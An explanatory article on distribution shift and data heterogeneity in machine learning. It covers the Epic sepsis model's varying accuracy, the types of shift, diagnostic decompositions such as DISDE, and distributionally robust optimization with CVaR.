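# Modelling and exploiting data heterogeneity under distribution shift in machine learning

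## What are distribution shift and data heterogeneity?

A machine learning model learns from past examples and then makes predictions about new ones. The standard theory of why this works assumes that both sets of examples come from the same probability distribution, but often they do not. For example, a hospital may install a model trained on other hospitals' records, or a lender may score this year's applicants with a model trained on applicants from five years ago. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution that produced the training data and the distribution on which people use the model. Data heterogeneity means that the data, in training and in use, come from a mixture of distributions, for example because they cover several hospitals, years or kinds of patient. The two topics belong together because differences within the training data are often the only evidence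 available before deployment of how the data in use will differ from the training data.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2023) put distribution shift and data heterogeneity into one framework in *Modeling and Exploiting Data Heterogeneity under Distribution Shifts*, a tutorial at the NeurIPS machine learning conference. Researchers in statistics, economics, operations research and causal inference had long studied parts of the problem separately. The tutorial proposes working out what kind of heterogeneity an application has before choosing a learning method. One of its main examples is a hospital model that many institutions installed without doing this first.

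### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment matters a great deal. More than half of US hospitals use records software from Epic Systems, which offers them a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic built the first version from the records of about 400,000 patients in three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The company reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

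*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's health system, of which 2,552 (about 7%) involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold examined, the model raised an alert in 18% of all hospitalizations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whose clinicians had not given antibiotics in time, the cases where an alert could have helped most.

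Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from how the model was evaluated, not from Michigan's patients. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic counted as sepsis whatever hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores that the model produced after clinicians had acted.

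But the model's performance also varies a lot between hospitals within a single study. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, list AUCs ranging from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in one study. Their pooled estimate across all the studies they found is 0.65. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. The researchers suggest that sepsis may be harder to tell apart from a very sick patient's other problems.

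Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, measured an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model running silently alongside it. Local tuning probably explains some of the improvement, but the new version also uses a different algorithm, so the comparison cannot show how much. The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases still differs between sites. It is a score of 14 out of 100 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. More than 100 organizations were still using the original model in August 2025.

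### What ordinary training optimizes

Let X stand for the inputs (a patient's age, blood results and so on) and Y for the outcome to predict. The source distribution P is the joint distribution of X and Y that produced the training data, and the target distribution Q is the one the model meets in use. A loss function ℓ(f(X), Y) gives the cost of predicting f(X) when the truth is Y; the simplest one charges 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The risk of a model f under a distribution is its average loss there:

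R(f; P) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P.

P is not known exactly, so ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the n training examples. This is called empirical risk minimization (ERM).

The parts of a heterogeneous dataset are called environments or groups. An environment is a set of data collected under one condition, such as a hospital, a region or a year. A group is a part of the population that shares certain attributes, often the label combined with another feature, such as patients with both sepsis and cancer. One environment usually contains many groups.

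Now suppose the training set pools several environments, and environment e contributes nₑ of the n examples. Sorting the terms of the average by environment gives

average training loss = Σₑ (nₑ/n) · Rₑ(f),

where Rₑ(f) is the average loss on the examples from e. ERM therefore weights each population by its share of the data, whatever its importance or its share in deployment. Say 90% of the records come from a city hospital and 10% from a rural one. Model A errs on 10% of city patients and 50% of rural patients, for an average of 14%. Model B errs on 15% of both, for an average of 15%. ERM prefers A, although A is no better than guessing on the rural patients if the two outcomes are equally common there. Liu and Cui (2025), in *Data Heterogeneity Modeling for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, trace unfair decisions and false scientific findings, as well as poor predictions, to this pull towards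 the dominant subpopulation.

The weights cause harm only when a single rule has to serve all the populations. If the inputs reveal which hospital a patient is in, and the model is flexible enough and has enough data, ERM can learn a separate rule for each hospital and no trade-off arises.

### The types of shift

A joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y).

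The usual names for shifts come from asking which factor changes and which one stays put.

In an X-shift, also known as covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) builds one from Californian census records, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. About 25 or younger is the age of 80% of the people in the source data, but only 20% in the target data. A 50-year-old teacher with a given set of attributes is equally likely to earn that much in both samples. A model trained on the source data can still fail on the target data, because the source data contain few 50-year-olds and the model may have learned P(Y|X) poorly for them.

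In a Y|X-shift, or concept shift, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, so the same inputs go with different outcomes. The tutorial gives the example of one-bedroom flats, whose average rent it puts at $3,075 in Manhattan and $1,050 in Pittsburgh. If a table of listings records a flat's size and age but not its city, two flats with identical entries can have very different rents. Changing the definition of the outcome has the same effect. Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently, so a patient with the same chart could count as a case under one definition but not the other.

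Label shift corresponds to the second factorization: the frequency of the outcomes, P(Y), changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. Among the four health systems in the 2026 validation, the baseline rate of sepsis ranged from 2.2% to 7.1%. If this were purely label shift, septic patients would look the same everywhere, as would other patients, and only the rate would differ. By Bayes' rule, a patient with a blood result ten times as common in septic patients as in others would then have an 18% chance of sepsis at the lowest rate and a 43% chance at the highest. Label shift therefore usually changes P(Y|X) as well, but anyone who knows the new rate can correct for it. It does not change the AUC, which compares septic patients with the others regardless of how many there are of each. The spread in AUC from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals therefore cannot be due to label shift alone, and septic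 patients or the other patients must have looked different from one hospital to the next.

Subpopulation shift is a change in the proportions of groups that were all present in training. A hospital that opens a cancer centre keeps the kinds of patient it had and gets them in a new ratio. This category cuts across the others, and the rents show how. Suppose nine in ten of the one-bedroom listings in the training data come from Manhattan. With no city column and a squared-error loss, the best ERM can do is predict the weighted average,

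0.9 × 3,075 + 0.1 × 1,050 ≈ 2,870 dollars,

which is far too much for Pittsburgh. If the ratio in deployment is the other way round, the correct average for the very same row is about 1,250 dollars. A mere change of proportions has turned into a Y|X-shift. Add the city column and the relationship between inputs and rent is stable again; all that changes is how often each city appears, which is an X-shift. Whether P(Y|X) is stable is thus partly a fact about the world and partly a fact about which columns somebody chose to record.

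### Why tables and images differ

The same reasoning explains why Y|X-shift is a bigger worry in tables than in photographs. Let C be a variable that influences the outcome but is missing from the table. Then

P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X, C = c) · P(C = c|X), summing over the values c.

Even if P(Y|X, C) is the same everywhere, P(Y|X) changes whenever the missing variable C has a different distribution in the new place. For example, disease risk depends on habits and living conditions that medical records often omit. For incomes in California and Puerto Rico, the tutorial cites language as a missing variable. The two have different official languages, and the relationship between a person's recorded attributes and income changes most in occupations that depend on language skills.

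When a person labels a photograph by looking at it, they see the same pixels the model receives. X therefore contains nearly everything relevant to the label, and a photograph of a cow gets the same label in a new country. For this reason, Liu, Wang and colleagues expect strong Y|X-shift in vision only where the labels are very noisy, whereas in their census and traffic tables it accounts for most of the large drops in accuracy. The argument does not extend to a chest scan whose label comes from a laboratory test, since the scan may not contain everything that determines the result.

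Under X-shift, a single model could in principle be right everywhere, because the relationship between X and Y stays the same. There may be no such model under Y|X-shift, where that relationship changes. For example, the best rent predictor for Manhattan is a bad one for Pittsburgh, and improving a model's predictions in one city can make them worse in the other.

### A new mixture, or something new

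The tutorial draws a second distinction, which concerns how the target relates to the components of the training data. Suppose the training distribution is a mixture of K components, P = Σₖ αₖPₖ, where the weights αₖ add up to 1. The target may be a new mixture of the same components, Q = Σₖ βₖPₖ. In that case

R(f; Q) = Σₖ βₖRₖ(f) ≤ maxₖ Rₖ(f).

If a model performs tolerably on its worst component, it performs at least as well on every mixture of the components, even when the new weights aren't known in advance. The training data alone can support this guarantee if it contains enough examples from each component to measure the model's risk on it.

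Q may instead contain a component that the training data lack. The inequality then doesn't help, because controlling the risk on the old components doesn't reveal the risk on the new one. The tutorial illustrates the difference with two cases of an employment predictor. In the first, people aged 25 or under are overrepresented in the training data, and older people are scarce but present. In the second, the training data contain nobody over 25. Reweighting may well fix the first model, but fixing the second requires data on older people or some reason to believe that what holds for younger people also holds for them.

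### An example with a core feature and a shortcut

Models often fail under shift because they have learned a shortcut. The tutorial describes systems for predicting COVID-19 from chest scans that had learned to use the font in which certain hospitals labelled the images. Hospitals with more serious caseloads used particular fonts, so the font predicted illness, but it would stop doing so anywhere with a different labelling machine. A shortcut feature's relation to the label changes between environments, while a core feature's relation persists. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, gives a toy model with one feature of each kind, in which the core feature determines the label exactly. A slightly harder version, in which the core feature is right only part of the time, shows the conflict more clearly.

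The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature C and the shortcut S also take the values +1 and −1, and are independent of each other given the label. There are two training environments of equal size. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each feature agrees with the label, which is also the accuracy of a model that uses that feature's value as its prediction.

| Feature | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Pooled training data | Deployment |
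|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Shortcut | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |

ERM sees the pooled column. If it had to choose one feature, it would choose the shortcut, at 85% against 75%. Using both does not change the outcome. When the two features agree, the best prediction is the value they share. When they disagree, the probability that the shortcut is the correct one is

(0.85 × 0.25) / (0.85 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 0.75) ≈ 0.65,

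so the best prediction is again the value of the shortcut. The most accurate rule on the pooled data follows the shortcut every time. It scores 85% in training and 10% in deployment, while a model that used only the core feature would score 75% in both.

The optimization worked correctly, and ten times as much data from the same two environments would lead to the same rule with more confidence. Accuracy on a held-out test set from those environments would also be 85%. Pooling discards the one clue in the data, which is that the shortcut's agreement fell from 90% to 80% between environments while the core feature's stayed the same.

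This is a Y|X-shift if X includes both features, because when the features disagree, the shortcut is right 65% of the time in training and about 4% of the time in deployment. If X includes only the core feature, there is no shift. Whether the deployment distribution counts as new depends on how we divide the data. In any mixture of the two training environments, the shortcut agrees with the label between 80% and 90% of the time, so the 10% agreement in deployment is well outside the training range. But if we divide the data into four groups by label and shortcut value, all four occur in training. The groups where the shortcut and label disagree make up 15% of the pooled training data and 90% of the deployment data.

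In deployment, too, the shortcut could give higher accuracy than the core feature. Someone who knew how the data would shift could predict the opposite of what the shortcut indicates and be right 90% of the time. The advantage of the core feature is that it gives 75% accuracy without that knowledge, as long as its relation to the label persists.

### Why no method can work under every shift

The training data cannot establish that last condition. Zhao gives a version of this argument for inputs that never occur in training. Let A be a set of inputs with probability zero under P and positive probability under Q. Imagine two possible targets, both with input distribution Q, whose labels agree everywhere outside A and are opposite everywhere inside it. Both are compatible with the same training data, so a learning method that sees only those data must produce the same model for both. On each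 input in A, that model is wrong for one of the two targets. Its error probabilities on A for the two targets therefore add up to the probability of A under Q, so for at least one target the model is wrong on at least half of A, as measured by Q.

Even if the inputs stay the same, one target can keep the old labels while another reverses them. A model that is 85% accurate on the first is then 15% accurate on the second, and no algorithm is guaranteed to exceed 50% on both. Similarly, in the example above, one can always construct a deployment in which the core feature is the one that becomes unreliable.

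Every method for distribution shift assumes some link between P and Q. The assumption may be that P(Y|X) stays fixed, that Q is close to P or is a mixture of groups already seen, or that features stable across the training environments will remain stable. Zhao defines the general aim as keeping the worst risk low over a family of possible target environments, so the choice of family expresses the assumption. The aim is impossible if the family includes environments with arbitrary labels, but a family that is too narrow may leave out the shift that actually occurs.

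Some researchers try to make the assumption checkable. In testable learning with distribution shift, as Zhao describes it, the learner gets labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and must either return a model with low risk on the target or reject the target sample. The learner can use the unlabelled data to detect unfamiliar inputs, but not to detect whether the relationship between familiar inputs and their labels has reversed, so this approach still has to assume that some single rule does well on both source and target.

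## How can we find out what changed between two datasets?

A fall in accuracy shows that something changed between the source and target data, but not whether the model met unfamiliar inputs (an X-shift) or familiar inputs with different outcomes (a Y|X-shift). Testing whether the two sets of inputs differ does not settle this either. With enough data, such a test picks up tiny differences, and Namkoong, a researcher at Columbia Business School, notes in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* that not all shifts matter for a model's performance. It is more useful to know how much of the lost accuracy each kind of shift accounts for, since the two call for different remedies.

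### Splitting the loss into three parts

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method for finding out what changed between two datasets, called distribution shift decomposition (DISDE). It requires a trained model, source data, and enough labelled target data to evaluate the model, but not as much as training a new one would take.

Let R_P(x) be the model's average loss on source cases with inputs x, and R_Q(x) its average loss on target cases with the same inputs. If the relationship between X and Y is the same in both datasets, the two losses are equal for every x, so a gap between them is evidence of a Y|X-shift. But we can compare them only at inputs that occur in both datasets. If the source data contain nobody over 25, R_P is undefined for a 50-year-old, and no amount of target data can show whether the relationship changed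 at that age.

DISDE therefore makes the comparison on a third, artificial distribution of inputs. This shared distribution S has density

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

where p and q are the densities of the inputs in the source and the target. It is zero wherever either density is zero, and high only where both are high. If the source and target inputs have the same distribution, S is that distribution too.

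Nobody can collect data from S, but reweighting either dataset imitates it. The weights are

- for a source example: s(x)/p(x) ∝ q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),
- for a target example: s(x)/q(x) ∝ p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

Suppose we pool equal numbers of source and target inputs. The weight for a source example is then the probability that an input with those values came from the target. We can estimate this by training any classifier that outputs probabilities to tell source inputs from target inputs. If one sample is larger, we must correct for the proportions. Source examples get high weights when they look like target examples, and vice versa.

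With S in hand, the change in the model's average loss splits into three differences:

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]).

The source-to-shared term, E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P], changes only the inputs and keeps the source relationship between inputs and labels. It is large when the inputs common to both datasets are harder for the model than typical source inputs. Retraining on source data reweighted to resemble the target may then be enough.

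The Y|X term, E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P], measures how much the risk changes when the input distribution stays the same but the relationship between X and Y changes. If it is large, the old data may be a poor guide to the target, and the options are to label new target data or to find extra columns that make the relationship stable.

The shared-to-target term, E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q], is large when the model does badly on inputs that are common in the target but rare or absent in the source. The remedy is to collect and label more of those inputs.

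A hypothetical lender uses a model to predict which loans will default. Last year the lender made only small and medium loans, and this year it has added large ones.

| Loan size | Share last year | Share this year | Share under S | Error last year | Error this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 30% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Medium | 40% | 40% | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Large | 0% | 30% | 0% | none made | 50% |

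For small loans, pq/(p+q) is 0.6 × 0.3 / 0.9 = 0.2. For medium loans it is 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.2, and for large loans it is 0. Scaling these values to add up to 1 makes S half small loans and half medium loans. A perfect classifier would give a small loan a one-in-three chance of being from this year and a medium loan an even chance. Weighting last year's loans by those probabilities produces the same mixture.

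The error rate rose from 18% last year to 34% this year. On the shared distribution S, it is 20% with last year's relationship between X and Y and 25% with this year's. Of the 16 extra points, 2 therefore come from the move from the source distribution to S, 5 from the Y|X-shift in medium loans, and 9 from the move from S to the target distribution, mostly because of the large loans. Reweighting last year's data could affect only a small part of this increase, and the lender would probably do best to start by labelling more large loans.

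### The employment cases

Cai and colleagues tried the method on 2018 US census data, where the task is to predict whether a person is employed. They built each shift themselves, so they knew what result the decomposition should give.

In one case, the researchers deleted the education column, trained a model on data from West Virginia and tested it on data from Maryland. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, and education affects employment, so deleting the column creates a Y|X-shift. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. DISDE attributed 6.3 percentage points of the drop to the Y|X term, 0.8 to the source-to-shared term and 1.4 to the shared-to-target term, with standard errors of about a percentage point or less. When they restored the education column and retrained on West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

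The other two cases are the employment predictors described earlier. The predictor trained only on people aged 25 or under was 66% accurate on the general population. The shared-to-target term accounted for 17.2 points of lost accuracy, and the other two terms accounted for almost none. Fitting a new model with more people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%. For the predictor whose training data merely oversampled the young, the source-to-shared term grew to 2.0 points. The researchers took this as a sign that reweighting might work, and it raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%.

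In this last case, the shared-to-target term was 5.2 points, more than twice the source-to-shared term, so anyone who acted on the largest term would have paid for new data that turned out to be unnecessary. Cai and colleagues caution that the split between the two X-shift terms is somewhat arbitrary. Comparing the total X-shift with the Y|X-shift is more informative, and here the result was clear because the Y|X term was only 0.3 points.

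DISDE also works with other variables in place of X, including the features that a neural network has learned. The DISDE paper uses this to examine a failure in classifying land use from satellite images, where the training images date from before 2013 and the target images from 2016 onwards. It compares ERM with domain-adversarial training (DANN), which learns features whose distribution looks the same in the source and the target. DANN reduced the two feature-shift terms from 2.8 and 4.6 points under ERM to 0.3 and 1.5. But aligning the features made their relationship to the labels differ between the two periods. The term for this difference rose from about zero to 5.3 points, so the total loss of accuracy hardly changed.

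### How often the relationship changes

None of these terms shows how much of the lost accuracy a better model could win back. Large loans might be hard to predict for anyone. Liu and colleagues, who built the WhyShift testbed of census and traffic tables, use a measure called relative regret for this:

relative regret = E_Q[ℓ(f_P(X), Y)] / min_f E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)] − 1.

Here f_P is the best model for the source, and the minimum runs over all models of the same type. If the best model for this year's loans would get 25% of them wrong and the old model gets 34% wrong, the relative regret is 34/25 − 1 = 36%. If the best model would also get 34% wrong, the relative regret is zero, even though accuracy has fallen by 16 points.

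Relative regret was calculated for five tabular datasets that researchers often use to test performance across demographic groups. The largest group served as the source and the smallest as the target, for example white men and non-white women. Relative regret was small in all five datasets, so the model for the largest group was close to the best available for the smallest. Good performance on these datasets is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle a Y|X-shift.

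WhyShift has much stronger shifts, mostly between places. The 2023 version applies DISDE to XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. It gives these results for seven selected pairs:

| Task | Source and target | Accuracy drop (points) | Share from a changed relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moved home in the past year | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
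| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe traffic accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income over $50,000 | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

The last row is the constructed age example from earlier, while the other shifts occur naturally. In the larger set of pairs in the 2023 version, Y|X-shift accounted for over half of the fall in accuracy in 87.2% of the pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, and for over 60% of it in 70.2% of them. The introduction to the published paper instead gives a figure of 80% and describes 169 pairs as having such large drops, but an appendix to the first preprint shows that 169 is the total number of pairs in the seven settings.

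Wang, Liu and colleagues revised the study in August 2025 as *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*. The revision has 8 datasets, up from 5 in the 2023 version, and 172 pairs. It again finds that Y|X-shifts are the most common kind.

The result does not hold equally for every sort of shift. The 2023 preprint breaks down the losses for pairs with drops of more than 5 points. Among these, Y|X-shift accounted for most of the loss in all 24 states for income models trained in Connecticut. But X-shift accounted for more of the loss for accident models trained in Florida (5 of 7 states) and Minnesota (8 of 11), and in all four comparisons of insurance coverage between 2010 and later years. The strongest evidence comes from census data and comparisons between states. The figures also depend on which columns the tables contain.

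### Finding where the relationship changed

A single Y|X term gives an average over all the shared inputs. If small loans became easier to predict and medium loans harder by the same amount, the term could be zero. To find the inputs for which the relationship changed most, Liu and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. Train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and use its probabilities to weight both datasets towards the shared distribution.
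2. Fit one prediction model, f_P, to the weighted source data and another, f_Q, to the weighted target data.
3. For each example in the pooled data, calculate the gap |f_P(x) − f_Q(x)| between the two predictions.
4. Fit a shallow decision tree that predicts this gap from the inputs, using the same weights.
5. Report the parts of the tree where the predicted gap is above a chosen threshold.

The weighting lets both models learn from similar inputs. Without it, f_P and f_Q could disagree about older people merely because one of them was trained on few older people.

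A decision tree divides the data by yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person works more than 35 hours a week. Standard training picks the question that leaves the least variance in the gap within the two groups it creates. Total variance is the variance within the groups plus the variance between them, so the same question also separates the groups' average gaps as much as possible. Ordinary tree training therefore already searches for regions with unusually large changes, and it gives each region a short, readable description.

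### From California to Puerto Rico

The main demonstration uses the first row of the table above. The researchers trained an income model on 20,000 people from California and had 4,000 records from Puerto Rico to investigate the drop in accuracy there. In the first version of the study, accuracy was 81.7% in California and 71.4% in Puerto Rico. The demographic mix was similar. White men, for example, made up 33% of the Californian records and 35% of the Puerto Rican ones. But incomes were very different, as 41% of the Californians earned more than $50,000, compared with 11% of the Puerto Ricans.

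For XGBoost, the procedure picked out college-educated women aged 31 or over who worked about 35 to 49 hours a week in fields such as management, business, finance, law and education. For a neural network, it picked out a similar group, but the description did not include occupation. Jobs in these fields depend on language skills, which the income table did not record, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish.

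The original census survey also recorded each person's proficiency in English. With this column added, a model trained on data from California was 81.8% accurate there and 79.7% accurate in Puerto Rico, so the drop in accuracy shrank from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1. All 22 learning algorithms in the testbed improved in Puerto Rico. The column did not significantly improve accuracy in South Dakota.

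The experiment does not establish that language explains the difference in incomes. If Californians with limited English tend to earn less, a model given the language column will predict lower incomes for most Puerto Ricans, and those predictions will usually be right whatever the reason for the lower incomes. The model's 79.7% accuracy is also less impressive given how few Puerto Ricans have high incomes. If the test records have the same proportion of high earners as the full dataset, predicting that nobody in Puerto Rico earns more than $50,000 would be about 89% accurate. Liu and colleagues describe the case as a heuristic illustration, and claim only that the missing column may be one cause of the shift.

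They also tested whether the region could guide the collection of new data. They gave five types of model 250 additional labelled observations from Puerto Rico, drawn either at random from the whole population or only from the region. The observations from the region improved accuracy more. In an appendix to the 2023 preprint, they report the same pattern with 100, 200 and 300 observations. They also report that XGBoost and LightGBM, another tree-based method, easily overfitted f_Q when there was little target data, so they switched to random forests. However, finding the region requires labelled target data, which is scarcest at the start, when guidance on what to collect would be most useful.

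### Attributing the loss to particular variables

Other methods try to attribute a loss of accuracy directly to the variables responsible. *Why Did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a cooperative game, in which players produce a result together and the task is to decide how much credit each deserves. The players are the mechanisms that generate the data, such as the distribution of age, the distribution of income given age, and the distribution of the outcome given both.

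The Shapley value is the standard way to divide the extra loss among the mechanisms. It switches them from their source version to their target version one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the extra loss from each switch. Suppose switching the inputs alone adds 4 points of error, switching the relationship alone adds 6, and switching both adds 14. The inputs add 4 points if switched first and 8 if switched last, so their share is 6. The relationship adds 6 if switched first and 10 if switched last, so its share is 8. Averaging avoids having to choose an arbitrary order in advance, as DISDE does. But defining separate mechanisms requires a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, and for most tables nobody knows the graph. As Cai and colleagues point out, the approach also does not handle inputs that only one of the datasets contains.

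*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHIFT, a more recent framework that avoids the graph. It is designed to detect large drops in performance within subgroups, which a small average change can hide. For example, a hospital readmission model might be 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% in another, yet have become much worse for some patients. SHIFT tests whether any subgroup above a minimum size has lost more than a set amount of performance through an X-shift, and separately tests for a Y|X-shift. An expert chooses the minimum size and the tolerated loss beforehand so that SHIFT does not flag trivial changes.

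If SHIFT finds such a subgroup, it tests simpler explanations. For a Y|X-shift, a candidate explanation lets the outcome depend only on the old model of risk and a few chosen variables. SHIFT keeps the candidate if its predictions account for the loss in every subgroup to within the tolerance. It therefore flags a variable when the test fails to reject it as an explanation. With little data the test rejects few candidates, so a long list of flagged variables may reflect a small sample. Singh and colleagues leave it to a human expert to check which variables are true causes.

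SGShift, from *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025), keeps the source model and learns an update that uses as few features as possible while recovering the performance lost on the target data. The features in the update are the candidates for what drives the Y|X-shift.

Banks have a version of the same problem when a credit model's scores stop separating borrowers who default from those who repay. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk Model* (2026) proposes testing first whether a change in the composition of the portfolio explains the decline, then whether an X-shift does, and attributing the remainder to degradation of the model itself. This procedure is easy to audit, but the remainder also includes any errors from the earlier steps. For example, if reweighting fails because the old data contain too few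 customers like the new ones, a sound model can look degraded.

*TRACE* (2026) instead compares an old model with its replacement on the original source data. It bounds the change in risk using the size of the X-shift, the difference between the models, and how well each generalizes from its training sample. The bound can help us decide whether a replacement is safe to deploy, but it cannot reveal a Y|X-shift because the analysis assumes that P(Y|X) is fixed.

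### What a diagnosis depends on

All reweighting methods need the source and target to overlap, and overlap becomes rarer as the number of columns grows. *Mandoline* (Chen et al., 2021) identifies high-dimensional data and missing overlap as the main difficulties for importance weighting, which multiplies each source example by q(x)/p(x). An input 100 times as common in the target gets a weight of 100, and a few such examples can dominate the estimate. DISDE's weights are more stable because q/(p+q) cannot exceed 1.

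However, bounded weights cannot make up for a lack of overlap. With enough columns, a classifier may be able to tell nearly every source example from every target example, and the Y|X term then depends on the few it cannot tell apart. In an extreme case, where the source is rents in Manhattan and the target is rents in Pittsburgh, a city column separates the two perfectly, so the shared distribution is empty and the decomposition is undefined. The analyst has to choose columns that are informative enough to predict the outcome but do not identify which dataset each example came from.

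DISDE also requires labels. Source and target inputs are enough to train the classifier and measure an X-shift, but R_Q depends on the outcomes in the target, and a lender may wait years to learn which loans default. DISDE compares only two distributions at a time. It also handles only losses that are averages over individual cases, so it does not apply directly to worst-group accuracy or to the AUC, which researchers used to judge the Epic sepsis model.

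Even a precise estimate of a Y|X-shift does not identify its cause. A missing column, a change in people's behaviour and a change in how the outcome is recorded can all produce the same estimate. In the West Virginia case, the researchers knew that education was missing because they had removed it themselves.

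## How can training guard against a shift nobody has specified?

The diagnostic methods above need labelled target data, and developers often have none when they train a model. They can still decide how different the target might plausibly be, and train for the worst case within that range. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) does this by replacing the average training loss with

min over f of max over Q in 𝒰 of E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)].

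The set 𝒰, called the ambiguity set, contains the distributions that training should protect against. If 𝒰 contains only P, the objective is the same as in ordinary training (ERM). If 𝒰 contains the real target, the model's loss on it cannot exceed the maximum over 𝒰, even though nobody knew in advance which member it would be.

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea of optimizing for the worst distribution in a set to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so a set defined by these two values always includes some that plenty of past data would rule out. Later researchers therefore used the set of all distributions within a chosen distance, or radius, of the training data. The shifts this method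 protects against depend on how we measure distance.

### Reweighting examples or moving them

One family of distances, the f-divergences, compares how common each case is under the two distributions:

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(q/p)],

where q/p is the ratio of the densities and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-square divergence, and f(t) = t log t gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence. On a finite training set, every Q in such a set is just a different weighting of the existing examples, and the worst Q gives more weight to those with high loss. These sets can therefore cover a new mixture of the training populations, but not a population that the data lack.

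The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance by which we would have to move the examples to turn P into Q. If the best way to do so is to move a tenth of them by 5 units each, the distance is 0.5. The distributions in a Wasserstein set can include new inputs, as long as these lie near old ones. In adversarial training, a model learns from inputs altered slightly to make it fail. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) explains that this is a special case in which every input may move only within a fixed range.

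This freedom requires somebody to decide how many years' difference in age counts as the same distance as one year's difference in schooling. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, add that Wasserstein problems have tractable forms only in restricted settings, whereas f-divergence problems can be solved efficiently with large datasets.

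### The average loss of the worst-off fraction

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the easiest member of the reweighting family to interpret. At level α, it is a model's average loss over the fraction α of cases with the highest loss. It comes from finance, where Rockafellar and Uryasev used it in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* to limit the losses of investment portfolios.

CVaR is DRO over all distributions Q with q/p ≤ 1/α. If a group with distribution Q makes up a share β of the population, then P = βQ + (1 − β)Q′, where Q′ is the distribution of everyone else. Hence βq ≤ p, and if β is at least α, then q/p ≤ 1/α. Conversely, if q/p ≤ 1/α, then αq ≤ p, so a share α of the population can be chosen to have distribution Q. The ambiguity set therefore consists of exactly the subpopulations of size α or more. A low CVaR guarantees a low average loss for any group that large, such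 as rural patients or people over 50, and nobody has to name the groups or record who belongs to them.

Searching through all these distributions looks difficult, but a short argument avoids it. Write (z)₊ for z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. For any number η and any Q in the set,

E_Q[ℓ] = η + E_Q[ℓ − η] ≤ η + E_Q[(ℓ − η)₊] ≤ η + (1/α) · E_P[(ℓ − η)₊].

The first inequality drops the negative terms, and the second uses the cap on q/p. Both become equalities when η is the loss at the edge of the worst fraction α and Q puts as much weight as it can on the cases above η, and the rest on cases at η. This gives the dual form

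CVaR_α = min over η of { η + (1/α) · E_P[(ℓ − η)₊] },

which is an average over the source data. Training can minimize it over the model and η together, and examples with a loss below η have no influence.

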